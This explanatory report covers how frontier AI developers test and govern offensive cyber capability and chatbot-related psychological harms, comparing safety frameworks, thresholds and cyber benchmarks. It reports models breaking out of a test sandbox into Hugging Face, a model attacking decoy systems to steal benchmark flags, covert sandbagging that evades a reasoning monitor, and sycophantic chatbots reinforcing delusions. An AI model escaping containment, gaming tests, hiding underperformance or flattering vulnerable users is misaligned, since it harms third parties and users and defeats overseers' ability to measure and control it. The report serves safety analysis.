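# How frontier developers measure and mitigate offensive cyber capability and psychological harms from chatbots

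## What are the two harms, and what is preparedness work?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a model, they test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and add safeguards where the tests show a need. Much of that work now addresses two very different harms. A model with offensive cyber capability can help someone break into computer systems. A chatbot can also leave a troubled person worse off, for example by agreeing with a delusion or responding badly when they talk about suicide.

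On 27 December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named both harms in a post on X advertising for a head of preparedness, who would run the company's work on severe risks from new models. He wrote that the effect of models on mental health was "something we saw a preview of in 2025", and that models were now so good at computer security that they were "beginning to find critical vulnerabilities" (quoted in PYMNTS, *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’*). Both concerns had a basis in that year's events. Rogelberg reported in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (2025) that several wrongful-death lawsuits had accused ChatGPT of encouraging users' delusions or had linked its conversations to suicides, and that OpenAI had conceded that month that some upcoming models could present a "high" cybersecurity risk.

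The formal job listing was narrower than Altman's post. OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* lists the duties as building tests of dangerous capabilities, working out how those capabilities could cause harm, coordinating the safeguards and making sure the results inform launch decisions. Its examples of risk areas are "cyber, bio", and it mentions mental health only once, among the employee benefits. The new head would run OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets public rules on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it must do when a model has them. That framework has a category for cybersecurity but none for users' mental health.

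The post had already changed hands several times. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness*, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry out of it in July 2024 and two executives took over. One left the company within months, and the other moved to lead recruiting in July 2025. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team. OpenAI denied this, but both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The company's spokesperson listed cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all under the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

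### How an attack on software works

Suppose a company has a web page where customers upload documents. An attacker first looks for a vulnerability, a flaw that someone can use to make software do what it should not. For example, the program behind the page might mishandle a certain kind of file. Finding a vulnerability is not enough to break in, since most malformed files do nothing or only crash the program. So the attacker next builds an exploit, a working method or program that uses the vulnerability to gain access or control. Here it might be a file that makes the server run the attacker's commands. The attacker now controls one machine, which often holds little of value, and searches it for passwords and connections to further systems, continuing until they reach something worth stealing or sabotaging.

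Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to carry out these steps or to help a person with them, and it comes in degrees. A weak model can explain a well-known flaw. A stronger one can write the exploit once a person has pointed to the flaw, and the strongest can run most of the sequence alone. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached roughly this point. OpenAI said that, given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover zero-day flaws in a wide range of hardened systems and write the exploits for them, without a human directing it from one stage to the next.

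A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, so no fix exists and every copy of the program is open to attack. An N-day is a known vulnerability for which the maintainers have issued a patch; the N stands for the number of days since it became public. N-days stay useful to attackers because many organisations install updates late, and because a skilled reader can tell from the patch where the flaw was. Zero-days take far more work to find. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts attacks that use new zero-days among the most serious threats because they are unpredictable and scarce. They would no longer be scarce if a model could find zero-days easily.

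The target's defences also matter. A hardened target, such as a current browser or operating system, has several layers of modern protection, and one flaw is rarely enough to get through them. An attacker who takes over the part of a browser that displays web pages is still inside a sandbox, which isolates that part from the rest of the computer. Getting out takes a second vulnerability, and sometimes a third. Being able to exploit one old program is therefore weak evidence of being able to attack a phone.

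Defenders do much of the same work as attackers. A security team searches its own software for flaws and often writes an exploit to prove that a flaw is real and needs an urgent fix. The work differs only after that, when the defender repairs the program and the attacker breaks into it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the capabilities defenders use to find and fix weaknesses can also help malicious actors steal passwords and speed up attacks. A developer that trained the skill out of its models would therefore take it from both sides. In his post, Altman asked for someone who could do the harder job of giving defenders the best capabilities while keeping attackers from using them for harm.

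### How a chatbot can harm its user

The psychological harms require no technical skill and can develop in an ordinary conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* groups them into three categories: self-harm and suicide, mental health concerns such as psychosis or mania, and emotional reliance on AI. Anthropic's account of how it protects users of its chatbot Claude covers suicide, self-harm and delusions.

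Suicide is the oldest of the three concerns, and OpenAI had tests for it well before it had standard tests for the other two. Anthropic wants Claude to respond with care and direct the person to human support, such as a helpline, a professional or a trusted friend. A chatbot can fail at this by describing a method, by cutting the person off with a stock refusal, or by continuing a sympathetic conversation without ever directing them to someone who could help. The same words can come from a novelist, a researcher or someone hinting at their own distress, and Anthropic acknowledges that users' intentions are often ambiguous and that the right answer is not always clear.

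Delusions and mania are a different problem. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds despite evidence against it. Psychosis is a wider loss of contact with reality, of which delusions are one sign. Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, often with little sleep and grand plans. A chatbot does harm when it treats a delusion as true and builds on it, or encourages a manic plan. The user may feel that the idea is getting its first sympathetic hearing.

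Newspapers have called such cases "AI psychosis", a press term that is not a diagnosis, although some clinicians now use it. Hudon (2026), a psychiatrist, describes it in *Reports of ‘AI psychosis’ in patients are emerging* as an emerging shorthand with no formal standing in psychiatry. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, a schizophrenia researcher recalls that journalists began asking what it was. People already use the term in policy, clinical practice and lawsuits, and Chereches (2026) warns in *Over-Defined, Under-Operationalized* that those uses require a firmer definition than currently exists. A headline about "AI psychosis" may concern a person whose first episode was triggered by a chatbot, or a person already ill whose delusions happened to feature one. The developers' own terms (delusions, psychosis, mania) are safer because they describe the user's state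 without specifying its cause.

Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI described the tests it created for an October 2025 update to GPT-5 as covering "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment", and most of the difficulty is in judging whether an attachment is unhealthy. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may be lonely because of it, or may have turned to it because they were lonely. They may also be content and so not complain, and each of the chatbot's replies may look fine on its own. OpenAI now includes emotional reliance in its standard safety testing, along with mental health emergencies that do not involve suicide.

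Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them, contributes to all of these harms. It is a behaviour rather than a harm in itself, and it can do little damage, as when a chatbot overpraises a poem. But a sycophantic model tends to give up a correct position when the user pushes back, as Anthropic notes, and a person with a delusion is likely to push back. Anthropic also suspects a trade-off between a model's warmth and its resistance to sycophancy, so reducing sycophancy may make the chatbot less pleasant for everyone else. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade" over long conversations, Rogelberg reported, and the people who talk to a chatbot for hours may well include those who most need the safeguards.

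### Preparedness as a cycle

OpenAI calls its work on the most serious dangers "preparedness." Another of its job listings, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, describes the team's task as reducing AI threats that could become extremely severe. The team tries to predict what coming models will be able to do and to have safeguards ready in time. Other developers do similar work under other names.

The cycle begins with naming a harm precisely enough to test for it; "cyberattacks" is too vague. Developers write a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, by what route, and what a model would add to what that person could already do. They then test the model for the abilities that route requires. A careless test can make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker will give the model good tools and many attempts. Developers try to avoid this through full elicitation, which means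 using tools, prompts, time and computing power to bring out the most a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among the elements that developers' policies share.

Developers set capability thresholds to decide in advance which test results matter. A threshold describes a level of ability at which the developer must have certain safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. It must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and already during development for one that reaches Critical. Setting the level in advance makes it harder to explain away an awkward result when a launch is near, though people still have to judge whether a model has reached it.

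The developer next adds safeguards. It can train the model to decline certain requests, monitor how people use it, limit who may use it and protect the model itself from theft. The developer then decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The developer usually publishes a system card with the model, which is a report on its safety tests and safeguards. The process repeats for the next model.

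Three terms from the safeguards stage apply to both harms, but in different ways. A classifier is an automatic filter, often a small AI model, that detects whether a conversation falls into a forbidden or sensitive category. When one detects an attempt to build an exploit, the developer may want to block the reply. When Anthropic's classifier for suicide and self-harm detects a user at risk, a banner points the user to a helpline, and the conversation can continue. A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Attackers write jailbreaks deliberately, but a person in crisis may do something similar without thinking of it as a trick, for instance by asking about methods as part of a story. Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a legitimate request. In security, it stops defenders from testing their own systems, which delays their work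 and may leave a vulnerability open. In a conversation about suicide, it can turn away someone who had only just managed to talk about it.

### Who does the harm, and to whom

In the cyber case, a hostile user uses the model to attack third parties, such as the company with the upload page and the customers whose documents it holds. In the psychological case, the user is the one harmed, often without anyone intending it.

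A refusal is all the protection a developer needs to provide against an attacker, but a distressed user still needs help after being refused. A developer can also ask people who want powerful cyber tools to verify their identity, and security professionals have reason to comply. Someone becoming manic has no such reason and may not know that anything is wrong.

The two harms also require different tests. A model that can write an exploit for a hardened target has a dangerous ability even if it has never used it, so testers look for the most it can do. Any fluent chatbot can flatter a deluded user, so testers need to measure how often it does so, with whom and for how long. A threshold based on the ability to flatter would apply to every model or none.

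The division is not perfectly clean, because harm to third parties can occur without a hostile user. According to OpenAI, its own models escaped from an internal cyber test in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. Maundrill reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026) that OpenAI has since said it will revise the Preparedness Framework.

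OpenAI mostly keeps the two harms apart, though, including in the layout of its reports. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts the mental health tests, in which simulated users pressure the model, under "Health", next to a benchmark of medical questions. "Preparedness" is a separate chapter about fifty pages later.

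## Which harms do the developers' safety frameworks cover?

The Astra system card treats the two harms separately because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers offensive cyber capability but not psychological harms. The omission matters because a safety framework can delay a release. According to METR, developers' policies share conditions for halting development if a dangerous capability appears before suitable safeguards are ready. A developer can still test for a harm that its framework omits, and train its models to avoid it, but the framework will not require it to delay a launch over that harm.

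### OpenAI's categories and thresholds

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI set the threshold this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Its other safety work covers lesser harms.

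OpenAI's framework has three "Tracked Categories", areas of capability that the company measures before each major release. The first is biological and chemical capability, which could help someone make a weapon. The second is cybersecurity, which covers help with both attack and defence. The third is AI self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the model more capable.

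OpenAI also keeps a list of "Research Categories" for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet qualify for tracking. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests for these capabilities, and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible.

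The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. Before releasing it, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" that risk, and the company must also protect the model from theft during development. A model that reaches Critical creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, so OpenAI must have safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model.

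In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The main worry at this level is that attackers could run many more of the attacks they already know.

A model reaches Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

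- With suitable tools, it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

Both conditions require the model to work without a person directing each step, and both concern well-defended systems. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeats them almost word for word, so the definition had not changed when the company began to suspect that Astra might meet it. OpenAI later designated Astra Critical.

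The High capability level brings OpenAI more duties in cybersecurity than in the other two categories. Besides securing the model and guarding against malicious users, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment, in which the model acts against its developer's intentions, before using the model on a large scale inside the company. A model that is good at breaking into systems might also get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review posted online, describes the attention to this danger as welcome but the proposed safeguards as inadequate. It also raises moderate concerns about the thresholds, especially the cyber ones.

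Under the stricter rule for Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 does not specify them. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

Other parts of the framework also leave room for judgement. It does not quantify "sufficiently minimize", and according to the same review, it is not much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

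### What became of persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, rated risk as low, medium, high or critical. Version 2 dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no operational part in OpenAI's work. It also removed the persuasion category, which covered a model's power to change what people believe and do.

Persuasion was the risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework closest to the psychological effects of conversation. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns it to other parts of the company's safety work: the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence campaigns. OpenAI writes in the framework itself that it made the change because many of the problems need solutions from society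 as a whole and the risks do not fit the definition of severe harm.

The same passage contains the framework's only reference to users' emotional state. OpenAI says it continues to study, outside the framework, the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effect on emotional well-being. It wrote this in April 2025, before that year's wrongful-death lawsuits made the subject prominent.

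### Psychological harm against the five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI based these criteria partly on a framework from Meta. OpenAI's own framework does not apply them to delusions, suicide or emotional reliance, but it defines each criterion precisely enough for a reader to try doing so.

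**Plausible.** Psychological harm meets this criterion, which requires only an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. For example, a chatbot agrees with a user's delusion, the user stops taking medication or acts on the false belief, and someone dies. It would take thousands of such cases to reach the framework's scale, but a low rate is enough when the number of users is large. For illustration, if a chatbot with 500 million users gravely injured one in 100,000 of them, 5,000 people would be injured. The true rate could be far lower.

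OpenAI's criterion that a risk be **measurable** requires that OpenAI can build or adopt capability tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. Psychological harm fails this criterion as written. Developers test how chatbots reply to people in distress, but those tests measure behaviour rather than capability, and nearly every fluent model is capable of a bad reply. The results are also a poor guide to how many people will be harmed, because that depends on who the users are, how long they talk and what else is happening in their lives. Cyber benchmarks also differ from real attacks, but a model that writes better exploits makes worse attacks possible, whereas a model that is better at conversation may be either safer or more dangerous for a deluded user.

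**Severe.** The definition requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or comparable economic damage, but does not require them to come from one event. Enough suicides would therefore qualify. It is less clear whether a psychotic episode or a year of emotional reliance would, because the framework does not define "grave injury". Psychological harm can meet this criterion, but probably only if OpenAI adds up separate cases.

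The outcome must be **net new**, meaning that the same kind of actor could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. Suicide and delusions are much older than chatbots, and books, internet forums and cults have all reinforced false beliefs. But few people in 2021 had a companion available all night to help them work out each new detail of a delusion. Cyberattacks are also older than language models, but OpenAI tracks them because automation could change their scale. The same reasoning could cover psychological harm, but only with evidence that chatbots cause additional cases rather than featuring in cases that would have happened anyway.

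The severe harm must be **instantaneous or irremediable**, meaning that people feel it at once or that there is no feasible way to remedy it. A single case can be irremediable, as a suicide is, but severe harm in OpenAI's sense means thousands of cases, which would build up over months or years. In that time a developer could retrain the model or change the product, as OpenAI did with its October 2025 update to GPT-5. An attack on a power grid using zero-days might leave no time to respond. Psychological harm therefore fails this criterion too, assuming the developer notices the early cases.

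Psychological harm would be excluded from the tracked categories if it failed even one criterion, but it could still be a research category, since those are for risks that fail the criteria. The list of research categories is meant to improve measurement, so it suits a risk that developers cannot yet measure well. OpenAI could have included emotional reliance or the reinforcement of delusions there without setting a threshold or promising to delay a release.

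### Should a framework cover diffuse harm?

Diffuse harm is spread over so many people that it may be hard to see in any one group of them. One argument for covering it in safety frameworks is that a thousand deaths are just as serious when they happen one at a time in separate homes. Another is that a public rule is most useful where developers are tempted to make exceptions, and they have commercial reasons to be lenient about this kind of harm because users may enjoy a flattering chatbot and return to it.

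The closest published version of the argument concerns persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that the 2023 threshold for Critical persuasion described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. thezvi argues that society could not cope with such a model simply by preparing for it, and that a preparedness framework should track risks long before they become problems. thezvi also put the question to OpenAI's own model o3, and its answer was to restore persuasion at least as a research category. That answer is not evidence about the risk, but OpenAI certainly had that option. The objection applies less well to mental health, because it concerns an extraordinary future ability, while an ordinary chatbot can already agree with a deluded user.

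OpenAI argues that such problems need responses from society as a whole, but this argument is weak when the harm comes from its own product. Its case for relying on ordinary safety policy and product rules is stronger on practical grounds. A capability threshold that every chatbot has already crossed cannot help anyone decide which models to release. Delaying a new model may not protect anyone, because people will keep using the old one, which may handle a crisis worse. A developer can change its product rules within days and apply them to every model in service. A framework that covered every serious harm would also leave its staff less time for the sudden and irreversible ones.

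These points count against a capability threshold for psychological harm, but not against a release rule based on behaviour. A developer could promise, for example, not to release a model that handles simulated mental health crises worse than its predecessor. Such a rule would not fit the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI applies the framework only to new or updated models with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold. It would not cover an update that made ChatGPT much more flattering but no more capable.

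### Where other developers draw the line

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a similar purpose. Anthropic (2026) described version 3.0, released that February, as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around recommendations for the industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of the company's own goals, and Risk Reports that outside experts can review. In April, Anthropic empowered its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, to request an external review and approve the reviewers.

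Anthropic treats cyber ability less formally than OpenAI does. Its system cards report cyber tests in a separate chapter from the evaluations done under its policy. Readers can look up the cyber result in an OpenAI system card and find the duties that follow from it in the company's framework, but it is harder to trace how Anthropic's cyber results affect its decisions. Both companies protect users at risk of suicide or delusions through their ordinary product safety work.

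Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to covering psychological harm. Its thresholds are called critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the cyber level if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The same version introduced a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings over the course of their interactions with it, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

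Google DeepMind wrote the level for a powerful ability to manipulate that someone misuses. A chatbot that draws a user further into a delusion also changes beliefs over many interactions, but it can do so just by agreeing with whatever they say, without such an ability and without anyone misusing it. The level still shows that a developer can write a threshold for harm done through conversation. OpenAI had decided against writing one five months earlier.

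The February 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework covers cyber, chemical and biological risks. Meta committed not to release a model whose risk it rated high, and to stop developing one whose risk it rated critical. The cyber outcomes it lists include widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Such damage would consist of separate losses to many victims, so developers can include diffuse harm in a framework if they choose to.

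Microsoft's February 2025 framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 covers malicious use, including cyberattacks, and loss of control over a model. It sets a maximum rate of dishonest answers on a test of whether a model lies under pressure. A mental health rule would also have to govern a model's behaviour, but this one does not concern users' wellbeing.

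| Developer and framework | Treatment of cyber ability | Closest it comes to psychological harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Tracked category with High and Critical thresholds | Studies emotional well-being outside the framework; removed persuasion |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Tests reported separately from the policy's own evaluations | Handles user wellbeing outside the policy |
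| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Critical capability level for help with high-impact attacks | Critical capability level for harmful manipulation |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Covered, including large-scale scams | No category |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Covered as offensive cyber operations | No category |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Covered as malicious use | Limit on dishonest answers |

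The dates in the table matter because developers revise these documents often. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in less than five months.

### What the law adds

Developers wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now call for similar documents. OpenAI published a second framework in May 2026 to meet both. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and that the new document applies relevant parts of it to specific legal duties.

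The legal threshold for harm is much lower than OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the legal threshold, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that shut down a few hospitals might meet the legal threshold but fall well below the one in the Preparedness Framework.

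OpenAI did not lower its cyber thresholds to match. Its new legal framework adds a tier for weaker models and leaves the two serious levels, High and Critical, almost unchanged. At Tier 1, a model gives help equivalent to public resources, or useful technical assistance with known methods of attack. Tier 2 repeats most of the definition of High but adds the condition that the model substantially increases what small organisations can do. Tier 3 uses the definition of Critical.

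OpenAI's framework lists cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation as risk categories, but not mental health. Harmful manipulation does not seem to include it either, because OpenAI describes manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations, election interference and coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion as examples. OpenAI has set no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory. It believes that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before release, and it made a similar argument when it removed its persuasion category in 2025.

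The words "single incident" are another obstacle. A cyberattack that caused fifty deaths would be one incident, but a lawyer could easily argue that fifty suicides after fifty separate conversations were fifty incidents, even though the harm would clearly be serious.

European law may cover more harms than OpenAI's list does. The EU AI Act defines systemic risk partly by foreseeable negative effects on public health that can spread at scale, and a regulator could read this to include mental health. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health. A developer might therefore have to report a death linked to a chatbot even if its framework did not require it to test for that danger. So far, legislators have dealt with chatbots and mental health more directly in separate laws on companion chatbots and minors.

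### The planned rewrite

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would change the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach Critical. Both showed that a model can be dangerous while its developer is still training and testing it. OpenAI wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework, combining monitoring, alignment and security from training through release.

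Version 2 did cover dangers inside the company, but it relied on OpenAI knowing in advance which models were dangerous. The model that escaped was not being monitored. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rule that takes effect at a capability threshold cannot help if the developer wrongly judges a model to be below it. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

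OpenAI had apparently not released a new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, sets out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to continue. OpenAI wrote there that it was working on a framework to codify these practices, but did not call it the next Preparedness Framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life, from isolated research environments to protections against misuse after release.

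OpenAI therefore appears to have handled its first Critical model under rules it had expected to replace by then. Version 2 required it to specify safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI described Astra's safeguards in a separate announcement and judged them sufficient for release, but outsiders had no previously published standard against which to check that judgement. The August announcement is about the security and alignment of more capable models. It does not mention users' mental health or suggest that the rewrite will cover psychological harm.

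The dispute over the preparedness team arose in the same week. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and described the move as streamlining before a stock market listing. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI denied the report the next day. Constantin added the denial to the article and admitted that the outlet should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

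Both sides agree on how OpenAI has divided the work and differ mainly over whether the arrangement still amounts to a team. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group still reviews the evidence and the company's leadership still decides, so the reorganisation did not necessarily change who approves a release. But it may have changed who notices a risk that falls between two subjects, because Constantin concluded that no single team now has the whole picture.

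## How do benchmarks measure a model's ability to attack software?

A capability threshold is useful only if the developer can tell when a model has reached it. OpenAI had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. Developers get much of their evidence on cyber ability from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, mostly scored automatically. They also have experts supervise attacks on real software, but those tests are slow and cover few targets.

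Developers need such tests even for models they never trained to attack software. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 is a general-purpose model that was not specifically trained for cyber tasks, and thinks any cyber skill the model has probably reflects general gains in ability. A model that gets better at programming is likely to get better at finding mistakes in programs too.

### How an automated test runs

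Many cyber benchmarks follow the format of capture-the-flag contests, in which people practise breaking into systems. The organisers hide a piece of text, the flag, where an ordinary user cannot read it. A contestant who submits the flag has almost certainly broken in.

To test a model this way, the developer puts a target, such as a program with a known vulnerability, inside an isolated environment and hides a flag there. The model gets written instructions, a command line and ordinary security tools, such as a debugger for examining a program while it runs. It often gets the target's source code too. It then works as an agent, issuing a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next, sometimes hundreds of times. At the end, a program checks the flag.

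Benchmarks require a flag because a model can describe a break-in convincingly without achieving one. Designers also try to rule out copied answers. ExploitGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley and several partners, generates its flags during the test, so a model cannot have seen them before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that another benchmark, ExploitBench, reruns each exploit with the target's memory laid out differently. A value copied from one run will then fail in the next.

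A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers usually run each task several times. They also set a budget of time, turns or tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes). UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, averages five runs on its capture-the-flag tasks and allows up to 50 million tokens. Anthropic allowed 300 turns per attempt on ExploitBench and reported ExploitGym results for budgets of two hours and six hours. OpenAI capped tokens but not time on ExploitGym. A model may well score higher with a larger budget, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

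The isolation is meant to keep the attack away from real systems, but it has failed at least once. According to OpenAI, its agents were running ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face. To test Astra, the company used an updated version that stays offline throughout each run and prevents the model from installing software packages.

Poor isolation also spoils the measurement, because a model can steal the flag instead of doing the task. OpenAI built a separate test of this from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, adding decoy infrastructure that a cheating model might attack. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get into the decoys in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, while Astra never tried. A model that cheats this way may have considerable hacking skill, but its score no longer measures the skill the benchmark's designers intended to test.

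### Getting the most out of a model

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to rule out the second explanation. The first obstacle is the developer's safeguards, since a released model refuses many requests to write exploits and classifiers block others. Testing the public product would therefore measure the safeguards along with the ability.

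Safeguards can greatly lower a model's scores on cyber tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable is for the general public and has extra safeguards, while Mythos is for vetted users. When Fable's classifiers flag a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic found that the classifiers fired so consistently in its cyber tests that Fable performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. It therefore reports capability scores only for Mythos 5.1, with all safeguards off.

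Scores measured with safeguards off describe what an attacker could get by stealing the model or finding a jailbreak. OpenAI's published ExploitBench results for Astra likewise reflect the wider access it gives for defensive security work, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, rather than the default version. That access does not necessarily remove every safeguard.

Refusals can badly distort a score when testers leave them in the results. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as a success. The model's real ability probably lies between the two figures, which is a wide range to base a decision about safeguards on.

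Telling a model to keep trying can also raise its score. Anthropic ran ExploitBench both with a single uninterrupted attempt and with testing software that told the model to continue whenever it gave up early without a full exploit. With those prompts, the average number of steps that Mythos 5.1 completed rose from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16. The gain is modest, but any attacker could get it by typing the same instruction.

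A model's score also depends on the software around it, which passes the model's commands to the target, returns the results and may help the model keep track of its work. Anthropic used the uniform version supplied with ExploitBench, not one built for Claude. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it may not show the most that any one of them can do.

OpenAI tried several prompts and arrangements of this kind, and still calls its results a lower bound. Further training, longer runs or a better arrangement could raise the scores. A high score is therefore stronger evidence than a low one. If the test is sound, a high score proves that the model can do the task, but someone else might get a better result from a model that scored low.

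A model might also underperform deliberately, which OpenAI lists among its research categories as sandbagging. To see whether it could detect this, OpenAI told Astra and Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Both complied, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberately wrong answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. The experiment is not evidence that Astra sandbags without being told to, but it does mean that OpenAI could easily miss it if Astra did.

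### Exploiting a known flaw

The benchmarks cover different parts of an attack, and several skip the hardest search, which is finding a vulnerability. In ExploitBench, the model receives one of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI explains that the model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, but no example of an attack. An attacker exploiting an N-day, a vulnerability that is already publicly known, starts from a similar position.

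ExploitBench grades models on 16 steps in five tiers. The lowest tier covers reaching the faulty code, and the next covers making the program misbehave or crash. Higher tiers require increasing control over the program, up to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any instructions they choose. The target keeps most of the ordinary protections of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, but is not a complete browser, so an attacker who succeeded against it would still have to escape Chrome's sandbox.

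ExploitGym is much larger and covers more kinds of software. Its 869 tasks cover 502 flaws in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model receives the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and must use them to write an exploit that retrieves the flag. It gets no credit for partial progress. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than Sol and needed fewer tokens, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5.

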